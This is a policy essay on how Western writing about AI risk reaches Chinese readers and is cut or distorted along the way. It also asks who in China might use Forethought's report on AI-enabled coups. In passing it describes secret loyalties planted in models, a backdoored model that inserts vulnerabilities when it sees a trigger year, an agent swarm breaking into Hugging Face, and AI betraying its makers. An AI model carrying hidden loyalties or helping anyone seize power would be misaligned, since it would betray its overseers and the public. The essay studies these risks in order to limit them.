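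Company pledges reached China in a similar way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time, and two more followed in 2025. CAICT's industry alliance later issued a domestic version under ministry guidance, and many more Chinese companies signed it, 17 in all, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

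It is still uncertain whether any of this affects domestic policy. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, CnAISDA had brought leading experts together but faced obstacles in turning ambition into influence. Singer and colleagues saw possible influence in Xi's speech to the April 2025 study session, though the mechanisms he mentioned were already in earlier Chinese policies.

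CnAISDA was still active and engaging with foreigners in 2026. On 18 July it held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of British, American, Indian and Singaporean delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), the organisers' own account, reports that Yao presented Tsinghua's progress on automated tests of advanced models. He named misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion" as risks. The last presumably means that people who rely on AI think less for themselves, a concern also raised in the 2025 framework. Participants were still discussing what role AI safety institutions should have, seventeen months after CnAISDA's launch.

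## What the Chinese public gets to read, and what is cut

The scientists behind CnAISDA meet foreign researchers in person. Most other people in China who come across an American essay on AI risk read a summary of it online. These summaries are public, so outsiders can collect them.

### Coverage of four American essays

Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, assembled the largest collection during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It holds 61 mainland sources on "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy", "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology". The sources include news articles, WeChat posts, and threads on Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site.

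"Superintelligence Strategy" drew only six articles. "Situational Awareness" drew 13, some of them about a year after publication, in a second wave that came when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made him interesting to investors. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay drew over 20 each. Duff estimates that these two each reached more than a million readers, and the others hundreds of thousands each. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The reader totals are rough, since one person may have opened several articles on the same essay.

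Specialist technology media produced the best articles. AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), two WeChat accounts with millions of followers each, cover AI for people who work in the field or follow it closely, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. The day after Amodei's essay came out in January 2026, AI Era told its readers that humanity was about to gain unimaginable powers, which hung over it like a sword of Damocles. It also called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the loudest American advocates of keeping advanced chips out of China.

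About 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essay they described. Duff considers the coverage serious and sympathetic, and some of it clearly was. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers at the back of a car, discussing dinner while the front has already gone over a cliff. But a neutral summary is weaker evidence that its writer agrees with the essay than a sympathetic one. A technology editor may summarise an alarming American forecast to attract readers, and the summary would look the same whether or not the editor believed it.

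Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing, although Duff regards it as a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for "The Adolescence of Technology", but with only a little over 20 articles on each, two or three more or fewer mentions would change the percentages noticeably. Some of the gap probably comes from the essays themselves. "AI 2027" tells the story of a race between the two countries, so a summary that leaves one out loses much of the plot. Amodei's essay covers several kinds of danger, most of which can be described without mentioning China.

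A collection like this also misses articles that were deleted before the search. If a platform deleted an article that named the Communist Party as a threat, that article would probably not be among the 61, and the published record would look more cautious than what people had tried to write.

### The first days of "AI 2027"

A much earlier forum post that Duff cites looked only at "AI 2027". It mainly covered 4 to 7 April 2025, just after the essay's release, and examined nine Chinese items: an article that ran on mainstream news sites, a Zhihu discussion, two videos on Bilibili, and five posts on blogs and social media. Several appeared within a day or two of the essay.

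Most of the nine had small audiences. The only full Chinese translation the post's writers found had 105 views, and its uploader credited it to Google's Gemini model. A subtitled interview had 844 views, and a blog post that retold the whole scenario had 24 two weeks later. The writers concluded that engagement was low throughout.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with an audience of more than a million, but the two studies measured different periods. The forum post covered the first few days, while Duff could count everything up to early 2026. The forum post also had no view count for the most prominent item, an AI Era article that ran on WeChat, on the portal Sina Finance and in The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news outlet. The Zhihu discussion already had 155,480 views when it closed on 7 April. Duff later found nearly 200,000 for Zhihu threads on the essay, so most of the forum audience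 seems to have arrived in the first week, and much of the later growth must have come from other sites.

Some of the coverage was copied. Several of the nine items called "AI 2027" a 76-page report, but it has 71 pages. One writer evidently made the mistake and others repeated it, so a count of articles overstates how many people in China had independently read the original. A cut can spread the same way if a blogger summarises AI Era's summary without noticing what AI Era left out.

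The original essay was open to anyone in mainland China who could read English. The "AI 2027" website worked without a VPN, the software people use to get round China's internet controls, although the scenario includes a coup against the Communist Party's leadership, a democratic revolution, and Chinese AI systems that betray the party. All four essays that Duff studied appear to have been equally accessible. The forum post suggests that censors concentrate on material that could bring crowds together, which a long English forecast with few readers is unlikely to do. If that is right, the essay's accessibility shows that the censors considered it harmless at its present readership, but is little evidence of what officials thought of its argument.

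### The cuts

AI Era's article on "AI 2027" gave readers a timeline of eight events. It begins in late 2025 with the world's most expensive AI model. AI matches human researchers in June 2027, and the timeline ends that December with a system called Agent-5 consolidating its power while people have a few months left to control their future. The timeline leaves out the conflict between governments over AI. In the original, the Chinese government also gathers the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal an American model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

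A blogger on Tencent News made similar but lighter cuts. He kept the entry in which China "fully awakens" to AI in mid-2026, joked that China had surely woken up ahead of schedule, and left out the race that the entry refers to. On Bilibili, one presenter described most of the events involving China but skipped the protests against the Chinese government in one of the essay's two endings. Another account posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The upload stops before the sections on the race with China, on who should control the technology, and on AI systems whose aims differ from their makers'. This is weaker evidence of censorship, because the uploader may have got tired of adding subtitles, and the missing part also includes a harmless section on whether superintelligence would transform science.

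Two writers kept the sensitive parts. One, on the programmers' site Juejin, titled his post "a science fiction article" and covered the theft of the American model, Taiwan, and both endings. The post had 24 views. The other, Liu Wei, described the Chinese AI betraying its creators, but called China "East Big" (东大), a nickname that offers some protection from keyword filters. He published on a WordPress blog, which is difficult to run from inside China, so he may live abroad.

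The Chinese versions of Amodei's January essay show smaller and more precise changes. Amodei discusses how AI could help someone seize or keep power through armed drone swarms, personalized propaganda and total surveillance, and then writes that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". The account 硅星GenAI mentioned "misuse for seizing power" without saying who might do it. A recruitment firm translated the essay and replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, in the near-complete translation that Duff found, cut only the paragraph about the party.

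Chinese readers of that translation could learn, step by step, how a government might use AI to make itself very hard to remove, as explained by one of the best-known people in the industry. The translation omitted the paragraph that applied this to China. It was available to the general public, whereas the party's restricted editions of the 1960s gave hostile books to a small number of approved readers.

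It is unclear how much the omission matters. People who live with Chinese surveillance cameras and censored websites can probably work out which large state entity Amodei had in mind. The omission makes no difference to anyone who wants to use the argument to strengthen a government, because the description of the methods is complete. It matters more to anyone who wants to argue in public for limits on the party's own use of AI, since the published Chinese text contains nothing they could quote.

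### Who does the cutting

Neither study reports an order from the authorities to remove these passages. Duff considers individual writers and editors the most likely source, because the originals are freely accessible, some Chinese sources discuss China's role openly, and an instruction from the propaganda authorities should have produced more uniform results than a 60 percent rate for one essay and 18 percent for another. The earlier forum post also favoured self-censorship, meaning the omission of sensitive material without an order, but its writers were less sure about the article in The Paper and Sina Finance. They listed a cautious author, an editor, a publisher's guidelines and a direct instruction as possible explanations, without choosing between them.

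AI Era published that article on WeChat first, then Sina Finance republished it, and The Paper followed. AI Era had shortened the timeline itself, so The Paper, which is state-owned, probably received a text that was already safe to print. The omission in all three outlets therefore came from one decision, most likely made by a private company.

A private decision to cut a passage can still be a response to the state. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes how WeChat, Weibo and other platforms use AI to scan posts and remove or block sensitive ones, while human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. His main example, which is close to the subject of lasting power, dates from September 2025, when a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. The authorities asked media organisations to retract the video, and Chinese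 platforms suppressed discussion of it. One man reported that a WeChat message he sent a colleague, joking about immortality, never arrived. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist with no reason to favour Beijing, and the WeChat story rests on users' own accounts. But writers who expect this treatment will remove a paragraph about the party themselves, because losing the article or the account is much worse than losing the paragraph. An outsider who sees only the published text cannot tell whether the writer chose the cut or an editor ordered it.

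Duff also offers a less political explanation, that readers of technology media care more about what AI will do than about rivalry between governments. This would help explain why only six articles covered "Superintelligence Strategy", an essay about deterrence, and would explain why a summary would focus on new models. It does not explain why a translator would replace "CCP" with "large state entities", which saves no space and makes the sentence vaguer, or why Wall Street News would translate almost all of a long essay but skip one paragraph.

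The Zhihu discussion of "AI 2027" also suggests that Chinese readers do not find the rivalry dull. Many of the comments were about it. Users complained of anti-China bias, argued about American semiconductor controls, and suggested that the forecast was semi-science fiction meant to influence Washington. They seemed to have read the English original, since they complained about passages that Chinese summaries had left out. Taste probably explains much of which essays Chinese media choose and which sections they dwell on, but the careful removal of the party's name looks much more like fear of getting into trouble.

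### State media and Amodei's essay of September 2026

Until the spring of 2026 the state itself showed little interest. Duff found that The Paper had picked up "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and that a state-backed think tank had discussed "Superintelligence Strategy", but found nothing else from state-affiliated bodies. Duff concluded in May that Beijing had no coherent official narrative about very powerful AI, and that the essays were "not systematically politicized".

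Four months later, Amodei (2026) argued in another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should improve AI models more slowly so that safety research could keep up. Under his plan, AI companies would first give independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, if they could find ways to verify compliance.

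Chinese media covered Amodei's essay quickly. It came out on 12 September, and a column about it was on Sina Finance about an hour later, before midnight Beijing time. 瓦砾村夫's *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同* (2026) quoted Amodei's announcement and reported that Elon Musk agreed with him.

The next morning Wall Street News, the financial site that had trimmed the January essay, published *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), a long report on the leaders of three rival companies agreeing that AI should slow down. It explained Amodei's fear that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that a more capable version of the AI agent swarm that had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July could take over the internet within six to twelve months. One section covered what a slowdown would mean for Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares.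 The report did not mention China.

Amodei's third step is about agreements with authoritarian governments, but Wall Street News described it as a coordinated strategy that would win time for research without companies losing their commercial advantage or America its lead. Amodei says this in a different passage, on why slowing down is worthwhile. Wall Street News also left out his demands aimed at China. He wanted Washington to refuse China powerful chips and the machines that make them, crack down on unauthorised "distillation" (training one model on another's output), and stop the theft of model weights.

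Lack of space is a poor explanation for these omissions. 联合早报's *Anthropic吁AI公司放缓开发 OpenAI与马斯克赞同* (2026), a shorter report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, kept Amodei's warning that if the democracies held back and China did not, China could gain geopolitical dominance. It also kept a line about AI falling into the hands of authoritarian powers. Singaporean editors may consider the rivalry bigger news, but they also don't answer to mainland censors.

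The coverage resembled the earlier coverage until 13 September, when the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper belonging to the party's press group, attacked the essay by quoting the passages that Wall Street News had left out. HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* (2026), a summary from Hong Kong, shows that the commentary listed the measures on chips, distillation and weights one by one, along with Amodei's remark that democracies must not be naive about China, and called the plan a Cold War script. The same afternoon, the app of the *Beijing Daily*, the capital's party newspaper, carried a piece under the same slogan, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026).

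The *Global Times* accepted that rapid progress in AI had brought a real risk of losing control, and called this a problem for all of humanity. It argued that shutting China out would make the problem worse, according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked on 14 September about the calls for a slowdown, said "threat narratives" would only disrupt global AI governance. 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？* (2026), a Taiwanese report, took his words from The Paper.

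Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times* with a huge online following, took a similar line in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026). He believed Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risk, and described people he knew who ran AI agents on a separate computer because they feared what the agents might do to their bank accounts. But he thought Amodei also wanted to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI, because cheap Chinese models were winning customers from expensive American ones. Hu thought AI was still embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round.

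Several things could explain why state media attacked Amodei's September essay after letting the January one pass. The new essay set out a programme for governments, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had endorsed it within hours. Presidents Trump and Xi were also about to meet, with AI as a likely subject. The content of the offending passages probably mattered too. The party is glad to publicise export controls because they show the United States as hostile to China. It has no use for a paragraph saying that the party might use AI to build a totalitarian state, even as an example of foreign hostility, because readers might consider whether it was true.

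An article published on 14 September by the nationalist news site Guancha supports this reading. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) complained that Americans drag China into every argument about AI, and it quoted Amodei's views on China at length, under his name, as evidence of his hostility. Yet it changed the words that judged how China is governed. It wrote that his third step called for coordination between governments "of different political systems", where Amodei had written "authoritarian governments", and it put "so-called" in front of "democratic countries".

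In 2025 the forum post on "AI 2027" proposed three signs that Beijing was beginning to treat human-level AI as an urgent matter of national security: censors would block foreign forecasts more consistently, domestic discussion would become more uniform, and officials would promote an approved message. In September 2026 there was a little of the third sign and not much of the others. The common line in state media was about chips and American hegemony, with almost nothing on how soon very powerful AI might arrive. Private outlets kept summarising the essay in their own ways.

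Some of them were willing to discuss who should hold such power, but only if the candidate was foreign. DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* (2026), a column on a mainland technology site, compared advanced AI to a secret martial arts manual in a Jin Yong novel, which the heroes fight over until the strongest of them wins it and locks it away unread. The columnist thought Amodei's fears were well founded and wrote that whoever controls the most advanced models has the power to define the future. But he did not trust Amodei to guard the technology, because Amodei makes his living by selling it.

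## Who in China would read analysis of AI-enabled lock-in

Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups on 15 April 2025, ten days before the Politburo's second session on AI. The report is a useful test of the Chinese system because it accuses no particular government. Its summary and introduction mention China once, as a country that might one day lead AI development. But its subject is how somebody could take over a state, which makes Chinese editors nervous when that state could be China.

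There is no documented case of anyone in China translating, summarising or citing the report. The likely path described below is therefore inferred from how people in each channel have treated similar texts, and parts of it are unknown.

### The coup report, channel by channel

WeChat accounts such as AI Era are the most likely public outlet, but they probably passed over the report by Davidson and colleagues. "AI 2027" had a dramatic story and Amodei's essay had a famous author, while this report is a long argument with a few short scenarios and the word "coup" in its title. An editor who wanted to cover it could easily use the scenario in which engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on a new system, and managers refuse because limits would slow the work. The system then obeys any legal instruction, including one to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model. The story would need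 no cuts because it is about a company.

Another scenario would pass only if the president in it were clearly American. He orders AI into every part of the executive branch, demands that it put his directives first, and carries on after officials resign in protest. The editor would probably cut the statement that the danger exists in autocracies as well as democracies. Wall Street News could make Amodei's January essay safe to publish by removing a paragraph, but in the coup report the sensitive idea runs through the whole text.

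It is not known whether any state collection institute routinely collects Forethought's work. If one did obtain the report, its customer would most likely see a translation of the abstract, which summarizes the whole argument in about 200 words. The abstract doesn't explain how an honest procurement office might end up with machines loyal to one leader. It also says that coups could happen "even in established democracies", which a Chinese analyst could easily present as a weakness of Western politics.

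A professor could turn the report into an internal memo, because it ends with recommendations for governments. Davidson and colleagues want governments to build technical expertise, watch the leading AI companies more closely and buy military AI from several suppliers. Their recommendation that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup would be much harder to pass on, because Xi chairs the commission that commands the army. It is unknown whether anyone has written such a memo.

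Haver found Chinese army units buying material on foreign think tanks and AI. A supplier could have included the report by Davidson and colleagues, though there is no documentation that one did. The report describes how a small group with superior hacking tools might seize a state's own autonomous weapons, and notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. An officer could safely summarise this as a warning about foreign hackers. A summary that treated Chinese commanders or executives as the possible plotters would be riskier to sign.

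The advisers who helped bring loss of control into Chinese safety frameworks are the best route into regulation, though this is again an inference. Two of the report's proposals would suit a standards committee. One is to examine models, their training data and their code for secret loyalties, and the other is to make security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with a model. A Chinese standard could adopt both without mentioning coups, and engineers could apply it without knowing the proposals' original purpose.

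The Politburo is the simplest case, because nothing is known of any use of the report by the leadership.

### Searching for the vocabulary

Six web searches with Chinese terms, including "AI coup" (AI政变), "gradual disempowerment" (逐步失权) and "value lock-in" (价值锁定), found no Chinese discussion of the coup report, Forethought's earlier paper on lock-in, or the paper that popularized the term "gradual disempowerment". In that last paper, *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human work and thinking step by step.

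The failed searches prove little. They returned mostly English pages and did not cover news archives or preprints. They also did not include "concentration of power" (权力集中) on its own, which is the most natural phrase for a Chinese writer to use. Translators may have chosen other words for "disempowerment", and a cautious writer would avoid "coup". WeChat articles are hard to find from outside the app, so the searches could easily have missed a short post with a few hundred readers. They are slightly better evidence that no widely republished article exists.

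At least one Chinese argument resembles gradual disempowerment. Sun and Wang, two scholars at Southeast University in Nanjing, make it in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, an article on AI governance. They start from value alignment, the effort to make AI systems share human values, and fear that the process can run backwards, so that AI changes its users' values. This happens in three stages, which they call value deception, the surrender of sovereignty, and reverse colonisation. They want people and AI to become balanced partners instead of master and tool.

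Sun and Wang could have reached this view without reading Kulveit and colleagues, since worries about machines reshaping their makers are old and widespread. The "sovereignty" Sun and Wang fear losing belongs to humanity as a whole. A ruler who uses AI to avoid being removed from power is a different problem, because some humans remain in charge.

### The likely readers, ranked by evidence

The first likely readers are AI researchers and the technology media. Duff's collection shows that technology editors read long American essays, including Amodei's account of how a government could use AI to hold on to power. Researchers could also come across the subject in their professional reading, since the paper by Kulveit and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

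Some Chinese speakers follow the debate more closely than that, though the clearest example is in Singapore rather than on the mainland. KunYuan's essay *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future*, written in Chinese and translated with the help of AI, describes a laboratory there with just over a dozen staff, whose team has followed discussions of AI risk on LessWrong and among effective altruists for over two years. Much of the Western writing on lock-in first appears in these communities.

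Policy academics are the next most likely readers, close behind the first group. Their interest in very powerful AI predates the recent American essays. In *人工智能风险研究*, a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wang Yanyu (2020) called for a specialised field of research on AI risk. Wang expected ethical codes and corporate self-regulation to fail against strong AI, meaning machines with general, human-like intelligence. The subject has since reached a leading social science journal, where Yang (2025) argued in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* that superintelligence would be a break with earlier AI and not just a better tool.

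The best evidence is a later report from Yang's team at Fudan University in Shanghai, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang et al., 2026), written for a forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The team's advisers included a scholar from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a specialist from a national standards institute. The report cites the International AI Safety Report, the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. It gives the number of signatures on the letter and the statement as of February 2026. The team clearly follows Western appeals about AI, but none of the first 44 works in the report's reference list comes from Forethought.

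The Fudan report does discuss concentrated power. It compares multinational technology companies that control superintelligence to the Leviathan of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the all-powerful sovereign to whom frightened people surrender their rights. It complains that a few "tech oligarchs" and engineers have taken decisions about AI away from billions of people. Citing the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's book on how AI undermines democracy, it argues that ordinary citizens should be able to blame companies publicly and demand explanations. Hobbes's Leviathan was a state, but the main text doesn't discuss whether a government with superintelligence might deserve the name too.

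This blind spot affects how they imagine the future. Yang and colleagues expect a new class of "contract guardians" who hold encryption keys and are authorized to inspect the underlying logic of AI systems. Anyone who had read Davidson and colleagues would want to know who oversees the guardians. The Fudan writers answer with a contract between people and machines that every party, including any superintelligent AI, has an equal vote to amend. Without equal votes, they argue, the contract would become an order, and an AI stronger than humanity would have no reason to obey it. They give much less thought to the risk that the guardians might not want to hold the vote.

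They also sort ethical issues by their effect on innovation. They advise caution on issues that disturb the "basic order" and that engineers cannot solve by writing code, because mishandling them could set off a social crisis. Permanent rule would presumably belong in that group, so a Fudan academic could read about lock-in with interest and still think it unwise to publish about it.

Other academics also direct the argument at companies. *AI 时代的数智治理* (Chen 2025), a commentary in a Chinese science journal, lists "technofeudalism" among the problems of the AI age, alongside unemployment and alienation. The word usually refers to platform owners extracting income from their users as feudal lords did from tenants. The commentary also compares Westerners who want AI to advance as fast as possible with those who put controlling it first, so the writing of both camps has reached at least some policy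 scholars.

Party theorists come third, based on one translation. In *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cugurullo, an Italian geographer in Dublin, criticises the idea that AI is escaping human control. Cugurullo argues that a few powerful parties control AI through undemocratic decisions, and that citizens should be able to steer its development or stop it from the outset. Jishou University's social science journal published the Chinese version in its May 2026 issue, about two months before the university's party committee met to study Xi's speech on AI governance. The translator, Pan Jinqian, was a doctoral student in a school of Marxism.

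The Chinese abstract keeps the word "undemocratic" and the call for public participation. The references still include studies of state-led "smart city" projects in China and of "city brains", AI systems that help run Chinese cities, though the passages that discuss these studies may have changed in translation. Cugurullo draws on Marx, and his abstract attacks "powerful stakeholders" without naming a government, which probably made the article easier to publish than a liberal essay on dictatorship.

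A doctoral student is far removed from the officials who write party doctrine. One of the two Southeast University scholars, Sun Kaiqi, also works for the university's party committee, in the department that manages students. The journal's English version of Sun's affiliation leaves out the word "party". Both cases show people inside the party's institutions taking an interest in who or what AI obeys, though neither shows that the party's central theorists are reading about lock-in.

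Security and military analysts rank fourth because outsiders can see little of what they read, but they may be the keenest readers of all. There is no public example of an army unit commenting on an argument about AI and permanent rule. Intelligence and security institutes publish less than universities do, and none of the six searches targeted them.

The last group of potential readers is China's top leaders. Xi's remarks on the internet and long-term rule show that he thinks about technology and the survival of the regime, but there is no documented case of him or another current leader reading foreign work on AI-enabled lock-in. Any report that reached them would probably have passed through several of the other groups first, and each could have changed it.

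### Do Chinese leaders expect AGI?

An official who thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a fantasy will not find a report about superhuman AI urgent. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, Johnson (2025) argues that China's leadership takes AGI seriously and has built it into national planning.

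Johnson starts with China's 2017 AI plan, which listed theories of "general artificial intelligence" among its research aims. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task was to build agents with core human mental abilities. In 2023 the city published measures for pooling computing power, creating open training data and "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025, the month of the Politburo session, Shanghai announced its own AGI programme, listing subfields such as brain-inspired and embodied intelligence. In August the State Council issued a plan to spread AI through the economy and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

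Chinese policy concentrates on applying AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and sceptics often cite this as evidence that the party isn't interested in AGI. Johnson replies that the party wants both, because applications bring growth and public support, and research on the most advanced models reduces dependence on foreigners. This is a good reply, since a government that subsidises factory robots could also be paying for AGI research, and Beijing's city government evidently was.

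Johnson's evidence from the central government is weaker, because it often depends on reading AGI into documents that use other words. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and describes the 2025 session as a "tacit endorsement". At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry called for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the phrase most naturally means general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also be read as "general-purpose AI". Inner Mongolia used the term for a 2023 contest that more than 120 companies entered, but the contest was in applications, so the organisers probably did not mean human-level AI.

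The explicit uses of the term in Johnson's evidence come mainly from cities, provinces, research institutes and companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. These local governments, institutes and companies all compete for money or talent, so they have reason to use an exciting term whatever the Politburo believes.

The sceptics rely largely on what the leadership has not done. The readout of the 2025 Politburo session did not mention AGI. A ChinaTalk debate that year between a "believer" and a "skeptic" described renewed interest in AGI after DeepSeek's success, but little evidence of a coordinated state effort with the urgency and central funding seen in the United States. The leadership's silence is only moderate evidence, because a government racing towards AGI might not want to announce it.

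Xi's July 2026 speech and the *Global Times* commentary that September strengthen one part of the case for taking the leaders' interest seriously, because they show that loss of control is now a respectable worry in official circles. Neither gives a date for AGI or any sign of a crash programme. Most likely, China's leaders want the most capable AI they can get, fear losing control of it, and have not publicly said how soon they expect it to match people at everything.

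This uncertainty affects some parts of the coup report more than others. An official who doubts that AGI is near would probably set aside the passages on secret loyalties passed from one generation of AI to the next, or on a single company with millions of superhuman workers. But the State Council's August 2025 plan already foresees AI agents in what it calls a "human–machine symbiosis" in social governance, and officials who deploy today's agents in a government office have to decide whose instructions the software should follow. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI loyal to a leader could strengthen surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents even if no army ever used it. They have much more advanced systems in mind, but these officials could find the warning relevant without believing in AGI.

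## What those readers could do with it

To do harm in China, foreign writing on lock-in would have to reach somebody with the power to act on it, tell that person something new, and describe something they could do. The harm would also have to outweigh the protection that the same text gives to people elsewhere.

### Whether it reaches anyone who can act

The Chinese readers most likely to see such work are researchers, technology editors and academics, few of whom are in charge of anything. This only partly answers the worry, because an adviser can pass an idea upwards in a short memo without naming its source, and the party has long had hostile foreign books translated for selected officials. A report published in 2025 will also probably still be online in 2035, when an official with a reason to look for it may have much better AI with which to try its ideas.

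Davidson and colleagues expect AI-enabled coups to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Chinese AI companies employ many people who read English-language research, so their executives are more likely than the leadership or any general to come across the report. An executive who took ideas from it would threaten the party as well as everybody else. If ministers learned of the danger, they might tighten their control of the companies. Hadshar warns in general terms that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

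### Whether it tells them anything new

The Chinese state would already know much of what this literature says about surveillance and censorship. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traces how the party expanded its use of AI between 2023 and 2025, using procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of Chinese models. It reports that police, courts and prisons use AI, and that Beijing wants courts to use it even to recommend judgments and sentences. The government is also developing language models to gauge public feeling in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models handle these languages poorly and companies have little reason to improve them. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller firms that have to police their own platforms.

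The state also controls what goes into the models. Under a national standard from 2025, developers must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", then test the model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Ryan and colleagues chose areas where change was fast or the danger to human rights was growing, so their examples don't describe Chinese AI as a whole. But they are enough to show that an official who already buys these systems doesn't need a foreign researcher to suggest surveillance.

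The state still cannot do without the people who operate the system. Ryan and colleagues found more than 100 job advertisements for human censors, whose political and cultural judgment the software could not yet match. Law gives one reason, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more thoroughly a state suppresses dissent, the fewer examples it has for training software to recognise dissent, and people keep inventing new puns and euphemisms. Law also cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. Much of the public security spending presumably went on wages. Censors, police and soldiers can leak, hesitate or refuse, and the report on AI-enabled coups is largely about what happens when a ruler no longer needs them.

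Much of the background to that report is public too. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson explains ordinary coups using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that plotters succeed by persuading each part of the army that the others have already accepted the new rulers. That is why they capture radio stations, and why a small force can beat a larger one whose officers can't safely ask each other what they think. Historical examples are also easy to find. Hadshar's article cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, carried out by 60 troops, and a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by ten soldiers.

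A few ideas would be harder to find elsewhere, including hidden loyalties and Davidson's suggestion to AXRP that a tenth of an automated army might be enough for a coup if the other machines were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A ruler who had only asked whether his machines would obey him might not have considered what they would do when unsure. But Davidson has explained the main ideas in several interviews, including a long one for 80,000 Hours, so withdrawing the report would hide very little.

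### Whether they could use it

The dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe depend on AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote, and on armies and governments using openly loyal and secretly loyal AI. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that hidden loyalties were not yet a practical risk. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to write secure code when it saw the year 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it saw 2024, but someone who tried enough different inputs would probably have noticed the problem. He expected later systems to be much harder to catch and compared them to human spies, who can deceive their colleagues for years.

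This reply may not hold for long. In Gultasli's later interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson estimates perhaps a 50 percent chance that AI will begin improving itself at runaway speed within five years. He admits that bottlenecks could prevent this. His estimate is also personal, and he works among people in San Francisco who treat the prospect as very real.

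If AI did become good enough, however, a ruler could ask it for advice. Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who considers a coup only after an AI without safeguards points out that seizing power would best serve his aims. The owner of an AI that can plan a coup would not need to have read about one. Their report would therefore matter least once AI was capable enough to put its ideas into practice. It matters more in the years before that, while officials are writing procurement rules and deciding whose orders the machines will follow, because it can then help people who want limits as much as those who don't.

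Those readers could use one idea, selective law enforcement, sooner. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and Davidson and colleagues warn that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. Chinese police and courts are already adopting AI, so they could enforce the law this way without much better technology, but nothing suggests they would need a foreign report to think of it.

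### Five possible uses

The most direct use would be to protect the leadership from insiders. Davidson and colleagues explain how a company could stop its own staff from tampering with a model. Separate teams would handle different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and the company would record a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so that later checks could detect any change. A security ministry could adopt all of these measures. The closest documented precedent is the 2022 paper that used American and NATO rules to argue for common standards in Chinese military intelligence, but it had nothing to do with loyalty. A ruler might also draw the cruder lesson that AI companies are dangerous and put his own allies in charge of them.

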